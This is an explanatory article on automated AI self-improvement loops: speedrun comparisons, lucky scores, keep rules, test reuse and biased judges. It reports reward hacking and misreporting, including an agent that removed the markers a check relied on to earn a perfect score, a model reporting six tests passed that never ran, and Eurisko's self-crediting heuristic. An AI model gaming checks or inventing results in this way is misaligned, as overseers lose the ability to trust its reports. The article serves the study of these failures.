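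Secondary reports describe a longer run by Karpathy on nanochat, his small open-source chatbot project. The agent made about 700 trials and kept about 20 changes. Together, these changes reportedly reduced the training time of a larger model from 2.02 hours to 1.80 hours. If those second-hand figures are right, the arithmetic is:

2.02 / 1.80 ≈ 1.12

1.12^(1/20) ≈ 1.0058

Training became 1.12 times as fast, or about 0.58% faster for each kept change if all 20 contributed equally. They probably didn't, and one or two may account for much of the total. The loop ran 700 five-minute trials, which took 58 hours of training, and discarded about 34 of every 35. With so many trials and such small gains, some of the kept changes may have had lucky scores. Luck is less likely to explain the total, because the 12% speed-up was measured on a different model from the one the agent had worked on.

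### Agents and people on the same problem

A gain of 12% is hard to judge without knowing what people can achieve on a similar problem. One comparison is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible on eight H100 processors. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI agents, analysed the contest's history in April.

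Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. The average record made training about 4.6% faster, roughly eight times the average gain from a kept change in Karpathy's run. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a record can combine several changes and the early contestants started from code that was much easier to improve.

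Four of the records credit an AI agent together with a human:

| Record | Agent | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Hiverge | Better distribution of training across processors, and gates on connections that skip layers |
| 60 | Locus | Several steps of the loss calculation combined into one |
| 69 | Aster | More efficient use of memory in low-level code |
| 72 | Station | A higher minimum learning rate, and shorter texts at the start of training |

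METR classified every record by how deep its idea was and where the idea came from. The agents' four records all adopted or adapted existing ideas, and none reached the top two levels of depth. But METR warns against concluding that agents have shallower ideas than people, since recent human records are often similar. About a third of the records after the first 20 introduced a new idea. If agents introduced new ideas at the same rate, there would still be about a 20% chance that none of their four records did, since (2/3)^4 ≈ 0.2.

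The records do not show how closely people directed the agents, how many attempts failed or how much computing power the agents used. The agents may also have learned relevant ideas from their models' training data, including public code and papers.

In July, METR (2026) tried to compare the costs of agents and people directly by estimating an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people become better value than agents. Each further 1% improvement on the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. After spending more than $10,000 on preliminary agent runs, METR put the horizon between $0 and $3,000. On this estimate, agents are better value for at most about one such improvement, and possibly for none.

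### Is it only tuning?

A common objection to autoresearch is that it is just hyperparameter tuning. Hyperparameters are settings that people choose before training, such as the learning rate, and programs have tuned them automatically for years. Karpathy's own description gives the objection some support. In his launch post, quoted in Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, he writes that the agent looks for "better settings" of the architecture, the optimiser and the hyperparameters.

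One reply is that an agent that edits code can make changes that a tuning program cannot. A tuning program only adjusts a given list of settings. In the speedrun, the Station agent found that the compiled code had been silently ignoring one of those settings, a bug that people had missed for months. A tuning program could have tried every value of that setting without finding out why none had any effect.

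In AgentNAS, Jeong and colleagues tested how much it helps to let the model change the architecture. They let the model tune only the training settings of the first architecture it proposed for 160 trials. In a separate run of 160 trials, it could also change the architecture. On CIFARTile, tuning alone reduced the error from 69.6% to 57.2%, while changing both reduced it to 11.2%. Tuning alone helped on all six tasks, but changing both helped far more on five of them. But Autoresearch starts from a much better design, so its agent may have less to gain from changing the architecture.

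Tuning can also produce large gains. METR's lower two levels of depth include hyperparameter changes, software upgrades and modest adaptations of known methods. Together, these made the speedrun about 21 times faster, out of a total 31-fold improvement. Because speed-ups multiply, the deeper ideas contributed only the remaining factor of about 1.5. One record made training 30% faster mainly by switching to a newly released software library. The objection may well describe most of what autoresearch has found so far, but people made most of their progress on the speedrun in much the same way.

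### Do the gains survive scaling?

The speedrun's model has 124 million parameters, whereas the largest language models have hundreds of billions. A change that helps at one size may not help at another, and may even make the model worse. Human researchers have had similar trouble carrying changes over to new settings. In 2021, Narang and colleagues retested many published modifications to the Transformer under the same conditions and found that most helped little.

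Selecting designs at a small size can also mean discarding the better one. Suppose that design A has an error of 40% at 10 million parameters, and that its error falls by a tenth each time the network becomes ten times larger. Design B starts at 42%, but its error falls by 15% each time. These are invented numbers:

| Parameters | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 40.0% | 42.0% |
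| 100 million | 36.0% | 35.7% |
| 1 billion | 32.4% | 30.3% |
| 10 billion | 29.2% | 25.8% |

A loop that tests only at 10 million parameters will keep A, even though B is better at every larger size in the table. Such a loop could miss large gains. METR cites a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that the biggest gains in efficiency came from innovations whose benefits grow with scale, such as the Transformer. METR expects a speedrun idea with this property could transfer to large models, while tricks that help only at small scale probably will not.

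Genesys, a system that also uses language models to design language models, addresses the problem by scoring each design at several sizes. *Language Modeling by Language Models* (2025) defines the fitness of a design as its average performance on M tasks at K sizes:

F(design) = (1 / MK) × Σᵢ Σⱼ performance(design, task i, size j)

An average is safer than a single small test, but it can still favour the wrong design. In the example above, A has the lower average error over the first two sizes, at 38.0% compared with 38.9% for B. B has the lower average only when the networks with a billion parameters are included, and then by 0.1 points. The trend is more informative, because B's error already falls faster than A's between the first two sizes.

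Pepe and colleagues' scaling comparisons are valuable for this reason. The team reports that one AIRAformer scales 54% faster than Llama 3.2. If that advantage continued in much larger networks, it would matter more than the 2.4% accuracy gain of a different AIRAformer. But the AIRA designs have at most 3 billion parameters, and a trend at these sizes may not hold for networks a hundred times larger.

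The other evidence also covers a limited range. ASI-Arch's five finalists kept a small advantage when Xu and colleagues scaled them up from 20 million to 1.3 billion parameters. But they had chosen those five from well over a thousand candidates, partly on the results at 340 million parameters, so the result is little evidence of how often a typical small-scale gain survives. Karpathy's changes reportedly helped a larger model than the one the agent had worked on, but that model still trained in about two hours.

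At least one idea from a small-scale contest has been used to train very large models. The third speedrun record introduced Muon, a new optimiser developed by people, which was later used to train the Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. METR rates Muon as a breakthrough, the highest of its four levels. None of the agents' records had reached that level by April 2026.

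## How can a loop tell an improvement from a lucky score?

A few of the changes to nanochat that Karpathy's agent kept may have scored well by luck, because every test of an AI system involves some chance. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same agent can fix a bug on one run and miss it on the next. The score also depends on which tasks happen to be in the test. A loop that runs hundreds of tests and keeps the changes with high scores will keep some lucky changes along with real improvements.

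### A loop with nothing to find

Chen and colleagues calculate how much progress a loop can appear to make through luck alone. They imagine a "null loop", in which every proposal is exactly as good as the initial system. The loop scores the initial system and then N proposals, and it accepts a proposal whenever its score beats the current version's. Each score is the true performance plus a random error, drawn independently from the same distribution with standard deviation σ.

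Because only luck separates the scores, the second score has a 1/2 chance of being the highest so far, the third has a 1/3 chance, and so on. The sum of these chances gives the expected number of accepted changes:

accepted changes = 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1)

The loop ends with the highest of its N + 1 scores. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected gain it reports is:

reported gain = σ × m(N + 1)

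Here m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Suppose that an agent's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that the improver makes 99 worthless proposals. On average, the loop accepts about 4.2 of them. Since m(100) is 2.51, it reports a gain of about 2.51 × 3 = 7.5 points, although the true gain is zero. In the log, the score would rise with every accepted change, just as it would in a successful run.

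Real loops depart from these assumptions, and Chen and colleagues offer the result as a reference point rather than a limit. When all candidates attempt the same tasks, their errors are correlated. If the correlation were perfect, every worthless candidate would get the same score as the initial system, and the loop would accept nothing. Other departures lead a loop to accept more worthless proposals. In the null loop, each lucky score raises the score that the next proposal must beat. If a loop instead rescores the current version in every round, that score falls back, and a worthless proposal beats it about half the time. The loop would then accept about 50 of the 99 proposals.

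*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) reports an experiment close to the null loop. Small language models answered school mathematics questions while another model proposed edits to their prompt, and no large improvement was available. A loop that kept every edit that scored higher on 40 questions accepted between 13 and 21 edits per run, whereas the null-loop formula predicts only 6.5 accepted edits even for 1,000 proposals. On 120 fresh questions, 72% to 100% of the accepted edits brought no gain, and the weakest model ended 4.9 points below its starting score. These figures come from only three runs per model.

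### Measuring each candidate more carefully

The obvious remedy is to run each version several times and compare the averages. A standard formula gives the number of runs that each version needs:

runs = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / gain²

The 1.96 sets a two-sided significance level of 5%, so two equally good versions have a 5% chance of looking different. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a real gain of the chosen size. If σ is 3 points and the true gain is 2 points, the formula gives 35.3, so the loop needs 36 runs of each version. Detecting a 1-point gain would take 142 runs of each.

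Each run of 60 SWE-bench tasks cost Zhang and colleagues $350, so 72 runs would cost $25,200, more than their entire search. Testing all 99 proposals with 72 runs each would take 7,128 runs, and about 2.5 worthless proposals would still pass. Repeated runs also reduce only the chance variation between runs. If the tasks happen to suit a candidate, more runs on the same tasks will repeat the misleading result.

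A paired comparison gets more information from each run by comparing both versions on the same tasks. Only tasks that one version solves and the other fails help show which is better. In the invented bug-fixing example, adding a memory raised the score from 40 bugs to 46. The new version might have fixed the same 40 bugs and 6 more. If the two versions were equally good, each would be equally likely to win a task where their results differed, and the chance of the new version winning all six would be 1.6%. Or the new version might have fixed 16 new bugs and failed on 10 that the old version fixed. The chance of at least 16 wins out of 26 is 16%, so the same 6-bug rise would then be weak evidence.

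ZayxShawn's method, also called PACE, turns a paired comparison into a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1. Each time the two versions disagree, the stake grows by half if the candidate was right and shrinks by half if the current version was. If the candidate is no better, the stake does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The loop accepts the candidate as soon as the stake reaches 20, so it can stop early without raising the error rate. The drawback is that even a candidate that wins every disagreement needs eight wins, because six bring the stake only to 11.4. In tests with one known improvement hidden among noisy proposals, PACE accepted only that improvement and used about 18% fewer evaluations than the simple rule. But the 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so 99 worthless candidates could still produce about five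 false acceptances.

Luo, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessBank*, combine pairing with three attempts at each task, and require a gain about twice as large as its estimated standard error. When they removed this requirement on a benchmark of command-line tasks, the loop found apparent progress in 62% to 76% of rounds even after real progress had ended, so it ran to its limit of 20 rounds instead of stopping at 10. In this case, the requirement saved computing time and kept useless features out of the archive, but the final harness was equally good without it.

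### Checking the whole run

Developers can also leave the keep rule unchanged and rely on a sealed final test, a held-out test that compares the initial and final versions only after the loop has finished. This test makes only one comparison, however many candidates the loop tried. In the null loop, the expected gain on this test is zero.

Tasks reserved for a sealed test can't be used in the search, and the test can't show which accepted changes were lucky. Its scores are also noisy. If each score has a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 4.2, so two equally good versions could easily score 4 points apart. And the test doesn't help if its grader shares a bias with the judge that guided the loop.

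Another check, which Chen and colleagues recommend, is to run the same loop with shuffled feedback or with proposals that cannot help. Any gain measured in this control loop must come from luck. Unlike the null-loop formula, the control uses the real tasks and keep rule, and it includes any correlations between errors. But it can take as much compute as the real run, and developers need to run it several times because the false gain varies between runs.

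### Reusing one test set

In the null loop, the proposals are unrelated to the test, but a real improver reads the results and designs the next candidate to match. Suppose 5 of the 100 bugs involve date formats, and the improver adds a special instruction about dates. The score rises by 5 points on every repeated run, because the agent really is better at those 100 bugs. The instruction might do nothing on new bugs, where date formats may be rare.

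Ordinary significance tests assume that nobody used the test data to design the candidate, so they do not cover this case. Two methods from 2015 addressed it by limiting what people learn about the test set. The reusable holdout, by Dwork and colleagues, drew on differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to answers so that they reveal little about any single example. The Ladder, designed by Blum and Hardt for machine learning competitions, tracks the best submission so far and releases a new, rounded score only when a submission beats it by a large enough margin.

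Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, reduce the Ladder's answer to a single bit, which tells an agent only whether it has beaten its best result. The agent's choices can then depend on the test set only through a short history of yes and no answers. If H such histories are possible, the measured accuracy stays within this margin of the true accuracy:

margin = √( ln(2H / β) / 2n )

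Here n is the number of test examples and β is the accepted probability of error. With 50 submissions, there are about 14 million possible histories by the seventh improvement. On 5,000 examples, the margin is 4.7 points. For a benchmark of 100 tasks, the same formula gives a margin of 33 points, which is too wide to be useful.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, apply the same idea to keep rules. Their method, REUSE, tells the improver which candidate it has accepted, if any, and withholds all scores. It then divides one error allowance α among all the comparisons that could arise under any history of decisions. In round t, after p accepted changes and with K candidates per round, each comparison receives:

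allowance = α / [ t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1) ]

C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which p of the earlier rounds had an accepted change. With α at 5%, the probability of any false promotion (an accepted change that isn't a real improvement) in the whole run is at most 5%. This bound holds only if the test set is a fair sample of the tasks that matter and the improver receives no other information about it.

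With eight candidates per round, the allowance for each comparison falls from 0.16% in the first round to about 4 in 10 quadrillion by round 100, after three accepted changes. A candidate would then have to win more than 50 disagreements without losing any, which is possible with 10,000 test examples but hardly possible with 100 tasks.

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a loop in which a language model improved a program that classifies types of forest. Each run had 200 rounds with up to eight candidates, and a separate set of 50,000 examples showed which promotions were false. These are the results with 2,000 test examples, over 30 runs for each rule:

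| Keep rule | Promotions per run | False promotions in all runs | True gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best candidate if it beats the current version | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Evolutionary search ("Elite") | 14.3 | 89 | 6.72 |
| Test each candidate at 5%, similar to PACE | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Divide the 5% evenly over all comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

The evolutionary search had the highest share of false promotions, at 20.7%, and REUSE had none. But the simplest rule produced as large a true gain as REUSE, so its 75 false promotions did little lasting harm. REUSE's main advantage in this experiment was a trustworthy record of which changes had helped.

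REUSE's large lead over the even division is hard to attribute to the allowance, because REUSE soon becomes the stricter method. By round 10, after one accepted change, its allowance per comparison is already much smaller. With 10,000 test examples, REUSE gained 7.19 points and the even division gained 6.90. All of this evidence comes from one classification task with far more test examples than most agent benchmarks have.

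### Does reuse cause much overfitting in practice?

Researchers have reused the same public benchmarks for years, with less damage than worst-case theory predicts. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled images. As Bertran and colleagues recount, models scored lower on the new images, but improvements on the old test sets largely carried over. That year, Roelofs and colleagues also compared public and final rankings in over a hundred contests on Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions, and found little substantial overfitting.

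Bertran and colleagues suggest that successful methods are simple to describe. A researcher may see thousands of scores but keep only a short list of familiar choices, such as an architecture and a learning rate, and a list that short cannot hold much information about particular test examples. The team tested this with agents that ran on Claude Opus and trained models for eight tasks, from classifying images to predicting text. After each improvement, another model summarised the method in at most 32 tokens. A new agent, given only the summary and the training data, came within 5% of the original result in 38 of 41 cases.

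The agents' validation scores also stayed close to their scores on unseen data, even in runs of up to several hundred rounds. One-bit feedback worked as well as full scores. The agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation data itself and told them to maximise the score by any means. In that case, the validation result was over 10% better than the result on unseen data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

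Two other experiments support this. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the simplest keep rule overstated its final gain by only 0.43 points with 2,000 examples, and by 0.15 with 10,000. *AIRA_2* (2026) examines agents that enter Kaggle contests, whose results had been getting worse in long searches. It replaced the agents' own, changing evaluations with a fixed one whose answers the agents could not see. After 72 hours, the agents' average percentile rank was 76.0, compared with 56.3 without the fixed evaluation. Choosing the final entry on data the search had never used made little further difference, which suggests that the earlier decline came from noisy scoring rather than memorised data.

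This is good evidence for loops that train models and receive only a score computed from thousands of examples. It applies less well to loops that rewrite an agent's harness, which often have fewer than 200 tasks. On 60 tasks, a success rate of 50% has a standard error of about 6.5 points from the choice of tasks alone. When Luo and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine in their own setup, it selected a version that had solved 11 of 15 tasks in a single run but solved 8 on a second evaluation.

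Harness loops also reveal more about the test. The Darwin Gödel Machine's diagnosis step has access to the private tests, which is much closer to being given the validation data than to being told a score. The agents in Bertran and colleagues' experiment overfitted when they were also given aggressive instructions, so it is unclear how much overfitting the same access would cause in an ordinary loop.

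### When is a change safe to adopt?

A harness loop usually works from failures, so a change may solve some failed tasks and break others that the agent used to solve. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, give a condition under which the overall score must still rise:

L > (1 − Z) × D

Z is the share of tasks the agent currently fails. L is how much the candidate adds to the overall score through those tasks. D is the most the candidate's performance can change, up or down, on an average task the agent already solves. For an agent that solves 40% of its tasks, Z is 0.6. If D is 5 points, the candidate could lose at most 0.4 × 5, or 2 points, on solved tasks, so it is safe if it adds more than 2 points through the failed ones.

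A loop can only estimate these quantities. Cai and colleagues therefore subtract a margin for error from each estimate and accept the candidate only if a positive gain remains. The loop must also collect new reference data after every accepted change, because the changed agent fails different tasks.

The rule stops working as the agent approaches a perfect score. An agent that solves 96% of its tasks can gain at most 4 points, but with the same D the rule must allow for a loss of 4.8, so it would reject even a flawless fix. Cai and colleagues avoid this problem with a second rule that measures the candidate's actual losses instead of assuming the worst. Small gains are still harder to confirm. In the worst case, halving the remaining gap to a perfect score at least doubles the number of evaluations needed.

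### What a strict rule misses

A rule that demands strong evidence will reject some real improvements. Cai and colleagues generated 288 candidate changes for an agent that writes data science code. In audits on separate tasks, 95 appeared to meet their targets, but the validation rule had approved only 2. Many of the 95 may have been lucky, since each audit used only 56 tasks. But at least one rejected change was a real improvement. Its estimated gain on failed tasks in validation was 14.6 points, but the lower bound was 3.8 and the rule required 5. Further runs later supported an overall gain of at least 5.6 points on the audit tasks.

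A rule that screens out lucky scores is most likely to miss small gains. When ZayxShawn reduced the available improvement to about 18 points, PACE captured 14 on average, while the simple rule captured all 18 but also accepted some harmful edits. Karpathy's kept changes produced an average gain of about 0.58% each, so a rule that could detect only gains of at least 2% might have rejected nearly all of them.

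How much strictness is worth depends on the improver's proposals. Suppose that every proposal either adds 1 point or removes 1 point, that effects simply add up, and that scores again have a standard deviation of 3. A loose rule runs both versions once and keeps the candidate if it scores higher. A strict rule runs each version 36 times and requires a significant gain. After 100 proposals, the expected true change is:

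| Proposals that help | Loose rule, 200 runs | Strict rule, 7,200 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 in 100 | +9 points | +15 points |
| 10 in 100 | −31 points | +3 points |

When half the proposals help, the loose rule gains far more per run, so it suits a loop with plenty of ideas and little computing power. When most proposals do harm, the loose rule makes the agent steadily worse. Sun and colleagues' forest classifier resembles the first case, since careless acceptance did it almost no harm, whereas ZayxShawn's weakest model got worse.

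A loop can also use different standards for exploring changes and releasing them. Luo and colleagues add a harness to their archive based on its training score, once it passes a screening test, but they count it as an improvement only after a test on tasks that the search never used. Small samples limit this final test too. Their harness gained 5.1 points on SWE-bench, but with only 26 test tasks they could not rule out luck.

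## What if a change raises the score without improving the system?

A lucky score usually falls when someone repeats the test, but some false gains appear every time. An early example comes from Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford around 1980. Eurisko used heuristics, or rules of thumb, and could write new ones. Each heuristic had a rating of up to 1,000, called its Worth, which was meant to reflect how useful it had been. Lenat recounts in *EURISKO* (1983) that H59, one of the first heuristics the program wrote, soon reached 999, and that at first he couldn't see what it was doing so well.

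Douglas Lenat monitored H59, a heuristic in his program Eurisko, and found that it did no useful work. Whenever the program produced a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. In *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, Johnson (1984) wrote that the heuristic had in effect "learned how to cheat". This didn't require intent. Eurisko generated many rules and favoured those with high ratings, and a rule could get a high rating by taking credit for other rules' discoveries.

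This is reward hacking, which means raising the score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Repeating the test does not expose it. H59 could edit the list that determined its own rating, so it would have earned that rating on every run. Other ratings in Eurisko were sound. The program also designed fleets for a war game, where a gun could not edit the outcome of a simulated battle. It cut the Worth of energy guns from 500 to 100 after those battles showed that enough armour made a ship immune to them.

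### Tampering with the measurement

Zhang and colleagues saw something similar when they gave the Darwin Gödel Machine a different goal, which was to change the agent so that it stopped inventing the results of commands. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a very long record of commands and results to read, it sometimes wrote a command and an invented result as ordinary text, without running anything. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed when none had run.

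The system detected faked tool results by adding a special marker to the record whenever a tool really ran. If the marker appeared in text the model had written, the model was imitating a tool. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it could earn 1 point for having no detected fakes and then up to 1 more for using tools in every call to the model, so the highest possible average was 2.

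After 150 iterations, one agent had partly fixed the problem and scored 1.67. Another scored a perfect 2.0, but it had removed the markers that the check looked for. The wrong agent therefore got the higher score, and repeating the test would not have corrected this. Zhang and colleagues discovered the removal by inspecting the code changes, which the archive records for every agent.

The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents. They had found reward hacking more frequent when agents could see that code, so hiding it probably helped. But the agents could still edit the code that produced the markers, and a search over 150 versions can find an edit that disables a check even if no agent knows how the check works.

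### When the final grader shares the judge's bias

A loop can also produce false gains without any tampering. Chen and colleagues cite a robotics loop that repeatedly accepted changes to a robot's skills because they passed tests, although the robot never completed the task. The problem is harder to notice when the judge is a language model, because such judges systematically give higher scores to answers with certain qualities, such as length or plausibility. A loop that keeps whatever scores well will tend to select for those qualities.

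A held-out test guards against luck, so it seems like the obvious safeguard here too. But Chen and colleagues show that unseen tasks are not enough if the final grader shares the bias of the judge that guided the search. They write the two scores as follows:

judge's score = true performance + b + noise

final grader's score = true performance + λb + noise

Here b is the number of points by which the judge overrates a system, and λ is the degree to which the final grader shares that bias. It is 0 for a grader with unrelated errors and 1 for the same judge used in the same way. If the noise averages out and all scores are on one scale, subtracting the initial system's score from the final system's gives:

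measured gain − true gain = λ × (b of the final system − b of the initial system)

Suppose that a loop improves an agent's true performance from 40 to 43, while the judge's bias in its favour grows from 5 points to 17:

| | Initial system | Final system | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| True performance | 40 | 43 | 3 |
| Judge that guided the search (λ = 1) | 45 | 60 | 15 |
| Final grader that shares half the bias (λ = 0.5) | 42.5 | 51.5 | 9 |
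| Final grader with unrelated errors (λ = 0) | 40 | 43 | 3 |

The second grader measures a gain of 9 points on tasks that the loop has never used, but 6 of those points are bias. Adding more tasks would make that estimate more precise without removing the bias. Each change the loop accepts may add a little more bias, which inflates the measured gain. A constant bias would do no harm, because a grader that overrated both versions by 5 points would still measure the gain correctly.

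In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small language model, Qwen3-4B, answer school mathematics questions and judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Zhou then trained the model to produce more of the kind of answer it accepted, and separately checked its answers against the correct ones without using the results in training. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou used the same training method but rewarded correct answers, the inflation disappeared and accuracy rose by 3 points, so the false gain came from the judge and not from the training method.

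Other judges, which had no part in the training, also accepted more of the wrong answers:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B, a larger model of the same family | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1, from Meta | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3, from Google | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, when all three must accept | 44% | 55% |

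These figures come from the mildest of three runs. The panel's share rose from 44% to 65% on average across all three. So a grader from another company may still share the judge's bias, although Llama seems to have shared less of it than Gemma.

Zhou made the problem severe by having the model answer with almost no reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. The judge can overstate accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong, so it can overstate a weak model's accuracy by much more. When the model could reason first, it got 84% of the questions right before training, and the gap after training was only about 9 points.

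### What each remedy prevents

Lenat found H59's trick hard to block because Eurisko's rules had access to all of its code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually set aside a small layer of code that the rest of the program could not modify. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future systems could similarly have an unmodifiable part that evaluates the rest and can halt it. For this to work, the system must be unable to change anything that feeds into the score. In their experiment, that would have included both the markers and the code that looked for them.

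Protecting a judge does not remove its bias. Zhou froze the original judge so that training could not alter it, but it still accepted 89% of the model's wrong answers after training, up from 65% before. Keeping the judge's instructions secret would not solve this either, because its verdicts are enough to steer the search towards its weaknesses.

Adding more judges did little to help. According to Zhou, this is because they all respond to how plausible an answer looks. When an answer becomes more plausible, each judge is more likely to accept it, and so is any panel that combines their votes in the usual ways. Training the model against the unanimous verdict of several judges did not solve the problem.

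Changing the procedure worked much better. The judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to work out the solution while looking at the proposed answer, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one. A wrong answer can then pass only if the judge independently makes the same mistake, so the false acceptance rate cannot exceed the judge's own error rate, about 7% on these questions. On problems the judge got wrong 60% of the time, the same argument would guarantee only that it accepted at most 60% of wrong answers.

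Executable checks, such as running a program's tests, don't depend on what a judge finds plausible. Where they exist, they are usually the best final test, but they cover only the property they measure. The check for faked tool results was also executable, but it measured the presence of markers, which stopped being a sign of faked results once an agent had removed them.

### Replacing the grader during the search

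A loop could also replace its judge when a better one becomes available. But then scores from different rounds are no longer comparable, and the system might favour more lenient judges. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to control this. The name refers to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, that species must keep adapting because their competitors do too.

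The system searches for better agents and better graders at the same time. It divides the search into epochs, and within each epoch a single frozen grader scores all the agents whose work needs a grader. Meanwhile, the system tests possible replacements on a fixed reference set, such as research papers with known accept or reject decisions, or mathematical proofs that people have marked. At the end of the epoch, a new grader replaces the current one only if it does better on this set. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old grader and rescores earlier work as needed.

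The reference set limits how much worse a new grader can be. If every measured score on the set is within 2 points of the grader's true score, a new grader that scores at least as high as the old one can be at most 4 points worse. That would happen if the old grader's measured score was 2 points too low and the new one's was 2 points too high.

The clearest evidence that this can help comes from coding. Iacob and colleagues used an evolving code reviewer alongside the DeepSWE benchmark's own tests to guide the search. The resulting agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for an agent from a search with fixed evaluation. Both scores came from executable tests, so the reviewer's biases could not inflate them.

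Three AI systems did the final grading for proof writing, and one of them came from the same search as the new proof-writing agent. The panel gave that agent an average of 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a system designed by people. Without the search's own grader, the lead disappeared, with averages of 4.03 and 4.08. A bias shared by the grader and the agent would produce this result, although the differences are also small enough to be chance.

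The gain in paper writing held up better. At a similar search cost, four AI reviewers accepted an average of 38.8% of the new writing agent's papers, compared with 21.8% for an agent from the search with fixed evaluation. Without the reviewer that came from the new agent's own search, the figures are 42% and 26%. But one of the remaining reviewers accepted 2% of the new agent's papers and another accepted 81%, so at least one of them must be a poor guide to quality, and no human reviewed the papers.

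### Abilities without an executable check

Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that their paper-writing and proof-writing agents have no fixed reference of their own, so the researchers can identify the best writer within an epoch but not over the whole search. Chen and colleagues likewise say that a fixed reference makes it possible to compare successive graders, but not the work those graders assess.

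A grader can also do well on the reference set and still misjudge new work. The reviewer from the search with fixed evaluation agreed with the known decisions more often than the best reviewer from the Red Queen system, yet it accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. To correct this kind of bias, Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers that each displaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of both kinds of paper and agreed with 80% of the known decisions. It is unclear whether this reviewer is fairer, because equal acceptance rates are appropriate only if the two groups of papers are equally good, and nobody established that they were.

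The remedy for mathematics questions was to have the judge commit to its own answer and compare the proposed one with it. This does not work for research papers, because a good submission need not match the paper the judge would write. To estimate how much bias two graders share, developers need a reference whose errors are unrelated to the graders' errors. For open-ended work, that often means a panel of experts, who can read only a small fraction of what a loop produces. The experts also have to read new work, because the loop's output will have shifted towards whatever its current judge scores highly.

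The wider literature shows the same dependence on checkable answers. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked the signals that guide improvement, from formal verifiers such as proof checkers at the top to a model's assessment of its own work at the bottom. They observe that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger where the signal ranks higher. Training on a model's own output works in code and mathematics but degrades where nobody can check the answers, and automated researchers write fluent papers whose claims are hard to audit.

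## Do changes that help separately also help together?

A loop that tests one change at a time can make mistakes even when every score is accurate, because a change's effect may depend on what else is in the system. In the invented bug-fixing example, planning alone lowered the score from 46 to 43, and the self-check alone raised it from 46 to 52. Suppose an agent with both fixes 57 bugs because it can check its finished edit against its plan.

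The interaction between two changes, A and B, is the difference between their joint effect and the sum of their separate effects. If S is the score of each version, then:

I = S(A and B) − S(A) − S(B) + S(neither)

In the example, the interaction is I = 57 − 43 − 52 + 46 = 8. One change alone loses 3 and the other alone gains 6, which adds up to a gain of 3, but together they gain 11. A positive interaction means the changes reinforce each other, and a negative one means they overlap or interfere.

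A stepwise loop tests each change on top of those it has already kept, so there is no need to assume that gains add up. For instance, the 12% speed-up from Karpathy's kept changes was measured with all of them applied together. But when I is large and positive, the loop may reject a change before finding the other change that would make it useful. Here the loop discards planning at 43 and ends at 52 instead of 57.

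When I is large and negative, the loop may keep a part that is no longer needed. Suppose A alone adds 5 points, B alone adds 8, and both together add 6. A loop that tries A first keeps it, then keeps B because it adds 1 more point, and ends 2 points below B alone.

Interactions are also harder to measure than gains, because an interaction is calculated from four scores instead of two, and each score adds chance error. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, detecting a gain of 2 points takes 36 runs of each of the two versions, or 72 in total, by the formula for comparing two versions. Detecting an interaction of 2 points with the same confidence takes 71 runs of each of the four versions, or 284 in total.

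### Sixteen evolved agents

The most detailed evidence on how changes combine in real harnesses comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*. They compared four methods of improving a harness, all with GPT-5.4 as the model:

| Method | Version it builds on | Candidates it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| AHE | The newest | All that complete their evaluation |
| HyperAgents | A random choice that favours high scores and few children | All that complete their evaluation |
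| A-Evolve | The one with the highest score | Those that beat their parent |
| GEPA | A random choice among versions that are best on some task | Those that beat their parent on a batch of training tasks |

HyperAgents, which comes from *Hyperagents* (2026), can also rewrite parts of its own search procedure.

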